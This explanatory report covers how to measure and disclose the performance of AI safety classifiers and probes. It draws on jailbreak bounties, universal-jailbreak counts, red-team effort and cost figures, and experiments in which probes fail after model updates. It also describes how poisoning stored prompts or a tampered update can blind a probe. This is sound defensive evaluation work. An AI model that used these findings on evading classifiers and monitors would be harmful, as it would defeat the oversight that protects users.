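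The choice of curve mattered even more for the behavior frequency. With 1,000 test requests, the Gumbel method was off by a factor of about 6 on average, while the bell curve was off by a factor of about 11,000. Both methods used the same test requests, so the difference comes from what each assumes about the tail.

In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, or a keyword within it, because this takes little compute to calculate. However, a model can give the same help in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

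Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to supply better probabilities for such forecasts. With F for the share of test requests whose probability of harm is at or below some level, they calculate:

chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the level = 1 − Fⁿ

If one request in 1,000 exceeds the level, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests exceeds it is again 63%. The calculation was accurate when it used 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the other 70%. But this was an easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst test request. Above that level F is 1, so the predicted chance is zero however many requests users send. Forecasting above that level requires an assumption about the tail, as in Jones and colleagues' method.

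### Why the shape of the tail is hard to estimate

Statisticians often summarize the shape of a tail with the tail index, ξ. When ξ is zero, extreme scores become rarer at an exponential rate, as in the Gumbel family. When ξ is positive, they become rarer more slowly, and when it is negative, scores have a maximum possible value.

Suppose one request in 100 scores above some threshold, and an operator wants to know the score that only one request in a million exceeds. That score is above the threshold by 4.2 times the tail's scale parameter if the shape parameter ξ is −0.2, 9.2 times if ξ is 0, and 26.5 times if ξ is 0.2.

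Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the tail index can differ between two models that are nearly equal on simpler measures, namely the average score and the average over the worst tenth of answers. Zhou set five checks in advance. The two averages had to match closely, the sample had to contain enough extreme scores, the curve had to fit those scores, and the index had to stay stable when the threshold moved.

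Four open models each completed up to 30,000 prompts, and an automatic classifier scored the completions for toxicity. The checks caught three results that would otherwise have looked like discoveries:

- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. Only 100 scores were above the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.
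- The models' tail indices first came out between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. The toxicity scores were probabilities, and many were bunched just below the maximum of 1. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, which have no maximum, the indices at the highest threshold were between −0.18 and 0.
- One pair of models met the criteria at one of five thresholds. The difference disappeared when Zhou required the index to be stable at nearby thresholds.

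Zhou rejected the claim for the toxicity scores and for a second kind of score, which measures how unlikely the text is according to another model's probabilities, not how toxic it is. For the second kind, the curve didn't fit any model's extreme scores, so Zhou didn't go on to compare the tail indices.

This isn't strong evidence that tail shapes never differ. Only one pair of models had toxicity averages similar enough to compare. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10 that Zhou had set, and the procedure would detect a real difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time.

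Zhou also did not test Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which assume a tail shape instead of estimating one. The near-zero indices for log-odds are mildly encouraging for the Gumbel assumption, although they describe toxicity scores, not elicitation probabilities. But 100 extreme scores were too few to estimate the index reliably, so the ten values used in a forecast can hardly confirm the shape it assumes. The assumption needs to be tested separately on a larger set of requests.

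### What to disclose before extrapolating

A report that estimates or forecasts failures nobody has observed should state:

- **The requests.** Say where they came from, how many are independent, and why future requests should resemble them. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, and their forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt.
- **The attempts.** Give the sampling settings and the number of attempts per request, and say whether the figure describes one attempt or a user who keeps trying.
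- **The grader.** Compare its false-positive rate with the probability being estimated, and say whether experts checked its positives.
- **The altered model.** Report how often it gave harmful answers, how much of the estimate came from the few largest weights, and how the results compared with ordinary sampling where both were possible. Say that it may have missed some kinds of failure altogether.
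- **The tail.** Name the assumed curve, the transformation of the scores and the number of points used to fit it. Show how the forecast changes with a different threshold or number of points.
- **The distance.** State how far the forecast goes beyond the test set and how far anyone has checked the method. Jones and colleagues checked theirs up to a thousandfold.

How far a forecast must extrapolate depends on which requests it covers. The invented service handles billions of exchanges a year, but only about 18,000 of them are severe. Forecasting from 1,000 severe test requests to a year of severe traffic would therefore be an 18-fold extrapolation, well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. The forecast would still rely on next year's severe requests resembling those in the test set.

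## Reporting performance against deliberate attackers

The estimates so far assume that future requests will resemble those in the test. Deliberate attackers break that assumption because they keep changing a request until it gets through. The invented service's classifier misses 40% of ordinary severe requests. It might miss half of the severe requests from an amateur who spends an afternoon trying to evade it, and nearly all of those from an expert who already knows a reliable way past it.

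A leak rate under attack therefore depends on the attacker as well as the classifier. A report has to state the attacker's skill, what the attacker could see of the system, how long the attack lasted and how many tries the attacker needed.

Skill alone can make an enormous difference. In July 2026, the security nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four models with combinations of publicly documented techniques, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 with expert guidance. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), 63 of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The expert-guided attacks yielded 385 such successes. That is 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the guided ones, against the same safeguards. (The announcement could be read as giving 385 for both searches together, but its overall total of 448 is the sum of the two.)

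The time an attack takes also depends on what the attacker asks for. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the red-team lead at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that some requests take his team about ten minutes because companies have concentrated their defences on other kinds of misuse. He also says that some providers' latest models take about half an hour to break, while others take five hours.

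### Discovery rates in a bounty programme

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to obtain harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues paid outside red-teamers to attack four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The red-teamers received eight questions related to CBRN weapons and looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them.

Language models graded each answer against a rubric based on what a model without safeguards would say. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. An attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

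The rubric is needed because attacks can make a model's answers worse. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. A grader that checked only whether the model had refused would count some useless answers as successful attacks.

The main result is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The intervals below are not in the paper. They assume that discoveries are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events.

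| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

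Testers made 13 discoveries for the first system, a count that could plausibly have come from a true average of anywhere from 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing those limits by 695 gives the interval of 0.010 to 0.032.

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the first system's, but the intervals overlap almost completely. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would do this well or better about a quarter of the time. Testers would need to send each system roughly 2.2 million queries to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

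Finding only one vulnerability in the final system isn't strong evidence that it is less vulnerable than the first system, either. If the two were equally vulnerable, testers would find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries about 15% of the time.

Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities found in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, the first would have 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities found only about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but the table can't show which of them is best.

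The final system had a low discovery rate but also a higher refusal rate than the exchange classifier or the cascade, although Cunningham and colleagues measured its refusal rate over a different period. Its advantage in computing is much clearer, since it needs only 3.5% as much as the first system.

### Why the four rates are hard to compare

The intervals probably understate the uncertainty. A tester who finds one weakness may submit several attacks based on it, so the 13 vulnerabilities could come from far fewer independent ideas. Measuring effort by the number of queries also gives an expert's careful attempt the same weight as a minor automated variation.

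To exclude people using the free access for other work, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. But this rule makes the denominator depend on the classifier under test. A stricter classifier pushes more participants over the 5% line, which adds queries and can lower its discovery rate. The rule would also exclude a very skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifier.

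The programme also changed before testers attacked the cascade and the final system. Cunningham and colleagues:

- replaced four of the eight questions
- gave testers the earlier questions and rubrics to practise on
- raised the maximum reward to $35,000
- paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions
- stopped charging testers' queries against a limited credit

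The practice material probably made attacks easier to develop, while the lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that got answers to only six questions. The new questions could have been easier or harder than the old ones. The overall effect of these changes on the rates is unknown, so the safest comparisons are between the first two systems and between the last two.

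The results also depend on who took part. No bounty participant found an attack that got all eight answers from the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The rate of 0.009 per thousand queries therefore describes the bounty's participants, and a determined group of experts could succeed more often.

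A discovery rate is also very different from a leak rate. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries doesn't mean that one harmful query in 198,000 succeeds, because other people can reuse an attack once someone has found it. On the invented service, suppose the users who send the 30 severe requests that the classifier flags each day all learned an attack that worked three quarters of the time. If the classifier were the only safeguard, leaks would rise from 20 a day to about 42.

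### Success on a fixed set of attacks

A simpler test is to run a fixed set of attacks and report the share that succeed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of an earlier version of the classifiers on 10,000 synthetic attack prompts. Adding the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%.

This kind of test is easy to run, and anyone with the prompts can repeat it, so it works well for comparing versions during development. But an attacker could succeed far more than 4.4% of the time, because about 440 of the prompts still worked and someone who knew which ones could use them every time. The result also doesn't cover attacks nobody had thought of when the set was built.

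In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 98.2% of a fixed set of attacks seeking severe biological content, with a confidence interval of 96.8% to 99.5%. Such an interval covers the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts, but not the chance that someone will invent a new kind of attack.

On the same prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 10.3%, yet FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak against it. Either result alone would badly mislead readers about the service. The results differ partly because the fixed set contained prompts designed to break earlier GPT models, and partly because OpenAI tested the model without its production classifiers, whereas FAR.AI set out to test the safeguards as a whole.

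### Time and cost to the first success

Time to first success is easy to understand, and it roughly measures how much effort an attacker needs. For certain kinds of malicious request, the AI Security Institute reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

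A single time is a noisy measure, though. If the chance of a breakthrough were the same in every hour, an observed time of six hours would be compatible with a true average of 1.6 to 237 hours. The times for two equally robust models would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one comparison in 20. Expert teams probably work more predictably than this, and AISI may have had more evidence than one time per model. A report should still give every recorded time, including those for unsuccessful attempts.

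In Cunningham and colleagues' results, which system looks most robust depends on whether minimum or average discovery times are compared. The person who found the final system's one high-risk vulnerability estimated that it took 30 hours, the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. However, the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even if the systems are equally robust. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, slightly longer than the final system's one vulnerability.

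Neither figure includes the work of people who found nothing. Testers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the final system and made one discovery, which is compatible with an average of about 310 to 69,000 hours per vulnerability.

Cost estimates have similar problems. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost for those two above $14,200. If FAR.AI spent $14,200 searching each of those two models, that lower bound is too high, because a search of that size would still find nothing about 5% of the time if the average cost were only $4,700. Even $4,700 is about 80 times the cost for Grok 4.5 and 17 times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gap between the models is real for this set of attacks.

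These costs apply only to attacks that combine publicly documented techniques. Someone with a new technique might spend much less.

### Counting universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that defeats the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. Developers worry about these attacks because building a weapon takes many steps, and someone who has to find a new attack for every question is likely to give up or get caught.

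Testers disagree about how many questions an attack must answer to count as a success. Anthropic's first bounty required detailed answers to all ten of its questions. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions, but their headline result is that no attack on the final system answered all eight questions in half as much detail as the unguarded model.

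The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system got answers to more than five of the eight questions. That attack was a universal jailbreak for these questions under the majority definition, but no universal jailbreak was found under the all-eight standard. Under FAR.AI's rule, six answers out of eight would fall just short and seven would count. A report should therefore give the definition it uses and the number of questions for which each attack got answers.

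A count of universal jailbreaks can also omit people who got all the harmful content they sought. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demo protected by its classifiers. Nobody got the demo to answer all eight harmful questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, partly because it required feeding in parts of an answer. The other two got detailed answers with methods that didn't qualify as universal.

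The effort behind the demo's result depends on who counts as an attacker. Anthropic reports about 3,700 hours by 339 people, each of whom had passed at least one question. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours. An evaluator could therefore report the same jailbreak as one in about 3,700 hours or one in more than 10,000.

Some conditions made the demo easier to attack than a real service. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas on a live service it could investigate users who kept triggering them.

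### Success against the attacker's budget

A budget curve shows how protection declines as an attacker makes more attempts. The GPT-6 Astra card plots one for attackers that converse with the model and adjust their strategy based on its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts. OpenAI did not use these attackers in training, so the test gives some evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

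The curve, like repeated sampling, can reveal differences between models that look equally safe after one attempt. Attackers learn from failures, so their attempts are rarely independent, and evaluators should measure the curve at each budget rather than calculate it from the result of one attempt. They should also define what counts as an attempt, since one conversation may contain dozens of messages.

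Astra's curve shows only the model's own resistance, because OpenAI also ran this test without the production classifiers. The full service should be harder to attack, but the curve can't show how much harder, since the classifiers may miss the same attacks that get past the model.

A report that gives a single figure from such a test should also state the budget. The Astra card does this for a related problem, malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. In a test with the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

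### What "none found" supports

When testers find no successful attack, the result supports a claim about those testers and the effort they made. In Anthropic's first bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that is compatible with one discovery in every 1,000 hours on average. The later demo, with one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, fits comfortably within that limit, even though "none found" and "broken within a week" sound like contradictory results. (The questions, the version of the system and the feedback that participants received also differed.)

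The OpenAI system card for ChatGPT agent shows how much the results of attack testing can depend on the testers' access. FAR.AI tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of protection but not all. FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. This was limited evidence of resistance, because testers could find no complete bypass in 40 hours even if the true average were one every 13 hours.

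AISI found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the same product. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policies, neither of which is public, and they worked through four rounds of attacks and fixes. OpenAI says this access made vulnerabilities easier to find than they would be for a malicious user. The seven attacks show that FAR.AI's result could not have ruled out a universal attack, but not how quickly an outsider would find one.

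OpenAI also recruited 16 testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 (9%) exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. This percentage isn't a leak rate, because the testers chose which conversations to submit, and they considered 69 of the submissions safe but worth reviewing. To calculate a leak rate, OpenAI would need to count every attempt, including those nobody submitted.

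The Astra card also reports different results from outside and internal testing. Four private organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model capable enough to carry it out. They had feedback on which safeguard had blocked each attempt, but the card doesn't state their hours or number of attempts with this result. OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. The internal team could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, and one part of its automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours on the target model alone. Reporting only the outside result would have made Astra look more secure than OpenAI knew it to be.

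A null result can also become outdated when a new attack method appears. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of unsuccessful testing with older methods are weak evidence of how well a system would withstand the new one.

A test may also find no working attacks because the developer has already patched the known ones. OpenAI patched all seven of AISI's attacks on ChatGPT agent before release, so testers who repeat them should find that none works. That result would confirm the patches, but it wouldn't show whether other attacks exist or whether a small change would make one of the seven work again. OpenAI said it would share the updated system with AISI for further testing, but the system card includes no retest results. OpenAI acknowledges that people might discover new universal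 jailbreaks after release, and it relies partly on banning users and fixing new attacks quickly to limit the harm.

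## Writing the report and keeping it valid

The main results of an evaluation fit on one page. The table below is an example for the invented service, with an invented version history and attack test added. All intervals are 95%.

| Item | Entry for the invented service |
|---|---|
| System | Model 4.1, classifier 2.3, policy of 1 June; tested 10–14 June through the public chat interface |
| Threshold | Set to flag 0.1% of 100,000 harmless exchanges from the service's own traffic |
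| Population | 10,000 harmful exchanges in English, in the severity mix estimated for live traffic; experts wrote the 50 severe ones |
| False-positive rate | 0.10% of a second 100,000 harmless exchanges (0.08% to 0.12%) |
| Catch rate, low tier | 8,820 of 9,000 (98.0%; 97.7% to 98.3%) |
| Catch rate, medium tier | 855 of 950 (90%; 88% to 92%) |
| Catch rate, severe tier | 30 of 50 (60%; 45% to 74%) |
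| Severe leaks, end to end | 16 of 50 requests leaked at least once in eight attempts (32%; 20% to 47%); 60 of 400 attempts leaked |
| Severe leaks per day | About 15 among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges (4 to 40); up to about 3,700 elsewhere not ruled out |
| Attack test | Four outside testers, 120 hours, 20 severe questions; one attack, found after 31 hours, got detailed answers to 14 |
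| Grader error | Two experts agreed on the severe label 60% of the time; the audit's first grader finds about 90% of severe items, and experts rechecked everything it marked severe |
| Not tested | Other languages, images, files, conversations over ten messages, attackers who can see the classifier's scores |

Two entries need a note in the full report. The daily figure of 15 counts every severe exchange that the classifier missed, including some that the model then refused, so there should be somewhat fewer actual leaks. But correcting for the severe items that the first grader overlooks would raise the figure to about 17. In the attack test, one success in 120 hours is compatible with an average of anywhere from 22 to 4,700 hours per success.

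Before testing, the operator should also write down which results would stop a release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator thezvi complains that Anthropic should have made clear how high a score would have moved its model into the next category of biological risk. That complaint is about tests of the model's abilities, but leakage limits need the same clarity. The invented service's measured rate of 40% is under the 50% limit on severe misses suggested earlier, but the upper bound of its interval is 55%. An operator who waits until after testing to decide which of the two figures the limit applies to can choose whether the classifier passes.

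### Rewriting "97% of harmful content caught"

An operator with these results could announce that it catches 97% of harmful content. The data support a longer statement:

> In June, our classifier flagged 97% of 10,000 harmful test exchanges in English, at a setting that flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It flagged 30 of the 50 most dangerous exchanges (60%; 95% interval 45% to 74%). With the classifier and the model's own refusals combined, 16 of those 50 requests produced harmful content within eight attempts. After 31 hours, outside testers found one attack that worked on most of the severe questions. We cannot yet put a useful upper limit on how many severe answers reach users each day.

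The text now uses "harmful test exchanges" instead of "harmful content" because nobody has measured the catch rate on live traffic. Whoever has to approve the text will dislike the last sentence, but without it most readers would assume that the operator knows the daily number.

If there is room for only one sentence, it could be "Our classifier flagged 97% of harmful test exchanges but only 60% of the most dangerous ones."

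### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes several of these entries. For biology, OpenAI reports the model's own behaviour by tier. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones, up from 94.3% and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of harmless prompts, down from 98.9%. Reporting the harmless figure alongside the others lets readers see that the safety improvement came with more needless refusals.

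The table of these results gives no item counts or intervals, which matter a great deal near 100%. One failure in 500 prompts and ten in 5,000 would both give 99.8%, but the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1% in the first case and only about 0.4% in the second.

The card also reports an outside result that looks much worse. When SecureBio ran its BioTIER test on Astra with safeguards switched on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two figures are compatible because the prompts differ and BioTIER counts refusals, so a harmless answer to a dangerous question counts against the model. But the 82.9% combines all the requests. If they were the benchmark's 398 catastrophic and dual-use prompts, the refusal rate on the catastrophic ones alone could be anything from 73% to 100%.

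OpenAI describes the test data for its misuse monitor as a mixture of borderline cases from production, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. That description is a useful entry for the population row. The "not tested" row should be as specific as OpenAI's account of the gaps in a separate monitor, which looks for agents exceeding their instructions. That monitor doesn't run on one of OpenAI's APIs, and on some requests it can't link the steps of a conversation together.

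A rate can easily change meaning when someone restates it in a different unit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is a flag rate, so it includes correct flags. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's review of the model's system card, describes the safeguards as firing on something like 5% of a user's queries. If a typical session had ten queries and each affected session had one flag, 5% of sessions would be 0.5% of queries.

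The same review calls the range of blocked biology questions sometimes comically broad, but accepts the restrictions because users who dislike them can still use the older model. Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards would catch harmless requests and that it was working to reduce this. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology.

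Statements about a later version compare it with its predecessor. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both statements may be true, but the drop in blocks is not evidence that the safeguards are as robust, because blocks fall both when a classifier raises fewer false alarms and when it misses more harmful content.

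On the invented service, a 55% cut would remove 10,832 of the 19,695 daily flags. Only 9,990 of those 19,695 are false alarms, so the classifier would also lose at least 842 correct flags a day. A service where nearly all flags are false alarms could make the same cut without losing any correct ones. To support a claim of equal robustness, an operator needs catch rates by tier and attack results for both versions, measured on the same items.

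### What makes a report out of date

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) criticizes model cards for showing how safeguards performed at launch but not afterwards. SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly on models from ten developers. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most results were flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A report written in October would have been out of date for that model by mid-November.

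Four kinds of change can make a report invalid. The first is a new underlying model, which may be less safe than the old one. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in early tests GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were less resistant than GPT-6 Astra to attempts to bypass their rules, so it would have been wrong to assume that GPT-6 Astra's results still applied. OpenAI responded by making the new models refuse more, which it admits also limits some legitimate security research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the new models' card, thezvi welcomes the plain reporting but considers the problem only partly mitigated.

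A new model affects the report even if the classifier reads only the user's request and so gives the same verdicts as before. The invented service's classifier misses 20 severe requests a day, and the current model answers 16 of them. If a more compliant model answered all 20, leaks would rise by a quarter with no change in the catch rate.

The rates can also become wrong when traffic changes. A new group of users, such as biology students at the start of term, can suddenly raise the false-positive rate. New attacks mainly affect the attack row, but once people share an attack method, it becomes part of ordinary traffic and lowers the ordinary catch rate too.

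Revising a policy changes the labels and therefore every rate in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model's safeguards aim to block the same exchanges as Fable 5's, except that users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code. A flag on such a request would have been correct under the old policy but is a false positive under the new one. An operator has to relabel the old results under the new policy before comparing two versions.

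### Probes left frozen while the model changed

Updating the model causes an extra problem for probes because it changes the activations they read. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim measured what happens when an operator updates the model but not the probe or its threshold.

Shire and Kim trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set the threshold to flag 1% of separate harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with its successor and ran the unchanged probe again on the same test prompts. They tested 16 public updates, two of them also on a second set of prompts, for 18 comparisons in all. They say a probe "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls by half or more.

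| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Catch rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
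| Tulu-3-8B, last step of training | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17.4 is an average of the ratios from many random splits of the prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates. The catch rate doubled only because the probe flagged far more prompts of every kind.

The fourth row is more worrying because the probe went from catching nearly three quarters of harmful prompts to just over a third. An operator who watched only user complaints would have thought the probe had improved, because false alarms had almost disappeared.

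AUROC, which ignores the threshold, hardly moved in any of the 18 comparisons. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and an update shifts them up by one standard deviation. A threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts would then flag 26%, one set to flag 1% would flag 9%, and one set to flag 0.1% would flag 1.8%. Strict thresholds are affected most, since false alarms rise about eighteenfold at 0.1% but only fivefold at 5%. At the invented service, which uses a strict threshold, they would go from 9,990 a day to about 183,000.

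Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim found that the new average and spread of the harmless scores together accounted for the change in the false-positive rate, to within a factor of 1.5, in 90.5% of 63 cases. They registered their predictions for this test before they had any of its evaluation scores.

It is less clear how often a live service would see such failures. The probe failed closed in eight of the first nine comparisons, but eight of those nine comparisons replaced a base model with its chat version, which few operators would do with a classifier already running on the model. The other nine updates were mostly between chat models or between stages of their training, and the probe failed closed in two of them and open in one. In both closed failures, the update also changed the format of the text the model received. The format did not change in the open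 failure, but that is only one case. All the models were small, with at most nine billion parameters.

Safety training may be especially likely to make a model's probe unreliable. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model for 25 steps on general instructions and, separately, for 25 steps on safety data. In the worst layer, a probe's false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times its target after the safety training. Each result comes from a single training run, but an operator who fine-tunes a model to refuse more should not assume that its probe still works.

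OpenAI already trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models.

### Rules for retesting

The easiest check after an update is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and count how many are flagged. Across 156 combinations of model, prompts and layer, this check identified 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC. It also correctly cleared 89% of the remaining cases.

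If the false-positive rate has moved, the operator can reset the threshold on the same prompts. In all nine of the first comparisons, this brought the rate back to within 2% of its target without new labels. The probe may still catch fewer harmful prompts than it did before. After the Mistral update in the table's first row, the probe with the reset threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

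The stored prompts have to be protected from tampering. When Shire and Kim slipped ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the reset threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe then flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold on live traffic can also lower the catch rate, even without tampering. When the harmful share of the traffic rose from 1% to 5%, resetting the threshold as if the share were still 1% cut the catch rate to between 21% and 32%.

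A set of 1,000 is also too small for a 0.1% budget, so the invented operator should keep all 100,000 of its harmless exchanges.

Harmless prompts can't reveal a failure confined to one kind of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the update and lowered detection for one category of harmful prompt. For one of three targeted categories, the attack got past both the harmless-prompt check and the AUROC check in three of five runs. A small secret set of labelled harmful prompts, 47 to 99 per category, exposed all three. They designed this check after seeing the attacks, so it hasn't been tested against an attacker who expects it.

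The invented operator can use the same 50 severe items as its secret set. An update might make the classifier miss six items it used to catch and catch none it used to miss. Chance alone would produce a change that one-sided about 3% of the time. With fewer than six new misses, the operator can't tell whether the classifier got worse or the change was due to chance.

| Change | Rerun before relying on the old report |
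|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned model, or new prompt format | Harmless set, severe set, end-to-end test and known attacks; retrain any probe or reset its threshold |
| New classifier or threshold | Everything |
| Changed traffic | False-positive rate on a fresh harmless sample; a new audit of unflagged exchanges |
| New attack method | The new method and variations on it, against the whole system |
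| Revised policy | Labels first, by graders who can't see the classifier's verdicts; then every rate |
| No known change | Harmless and severe sets, on a fixed schedule |

The last row is there because an operator may not hear about a change. A company that rents a model from another company may get a new version without asking for it, and users don't tell the operator when they find a new way to evade the classifier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. An operator that ties reviews to release stages also needs regularly scheduled reviews to catch drift after the last stage.

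When a retest or correction changes a figure, the operator should note the change and its date in the report. The Astra card opens with a log of such changes, including OpenAI's revision of some health results after it found that it had set up the test wrongly.

### How much to publish

Outsiders can't judge a service's safety without its severe leak rate, but publishing leak figures may help attackers. The risk depends on which figures the report includes.

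Publishing the overall severe rate gives attackers little help. An attacker who tried ten severe requests on the invented service, eight times each, would have about a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, so they could learn in an afternoon that the safeguards sometimes fail. Rates for each subject are more sensitive because they show attackers where to concentrate. Test prompts, exact scores and attacks that still work are the most useful to an attacker, and readers rarely need them to judge the result.

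An operator could therefore publish results by severity tier and keep the breakdown by subject private. But a low average miss rate within the severe tier can hide one subject in which the classifier misses nearly everything. Publishing the worst subject's miss rate without naming the subject would reveal the problem and help attackers much less than the full breakdown would.

A report can withhold working attacks until the operator has fixed them. Similarly, in the Astra card, OpenAI withholds the names of products with software flaws while their makers prepare fixes. Delay works less well for jailbreaks, since a small variation may get past the fix. The delay can also become permanent, so the operator should commit to a publication or review date when it finds the attack.

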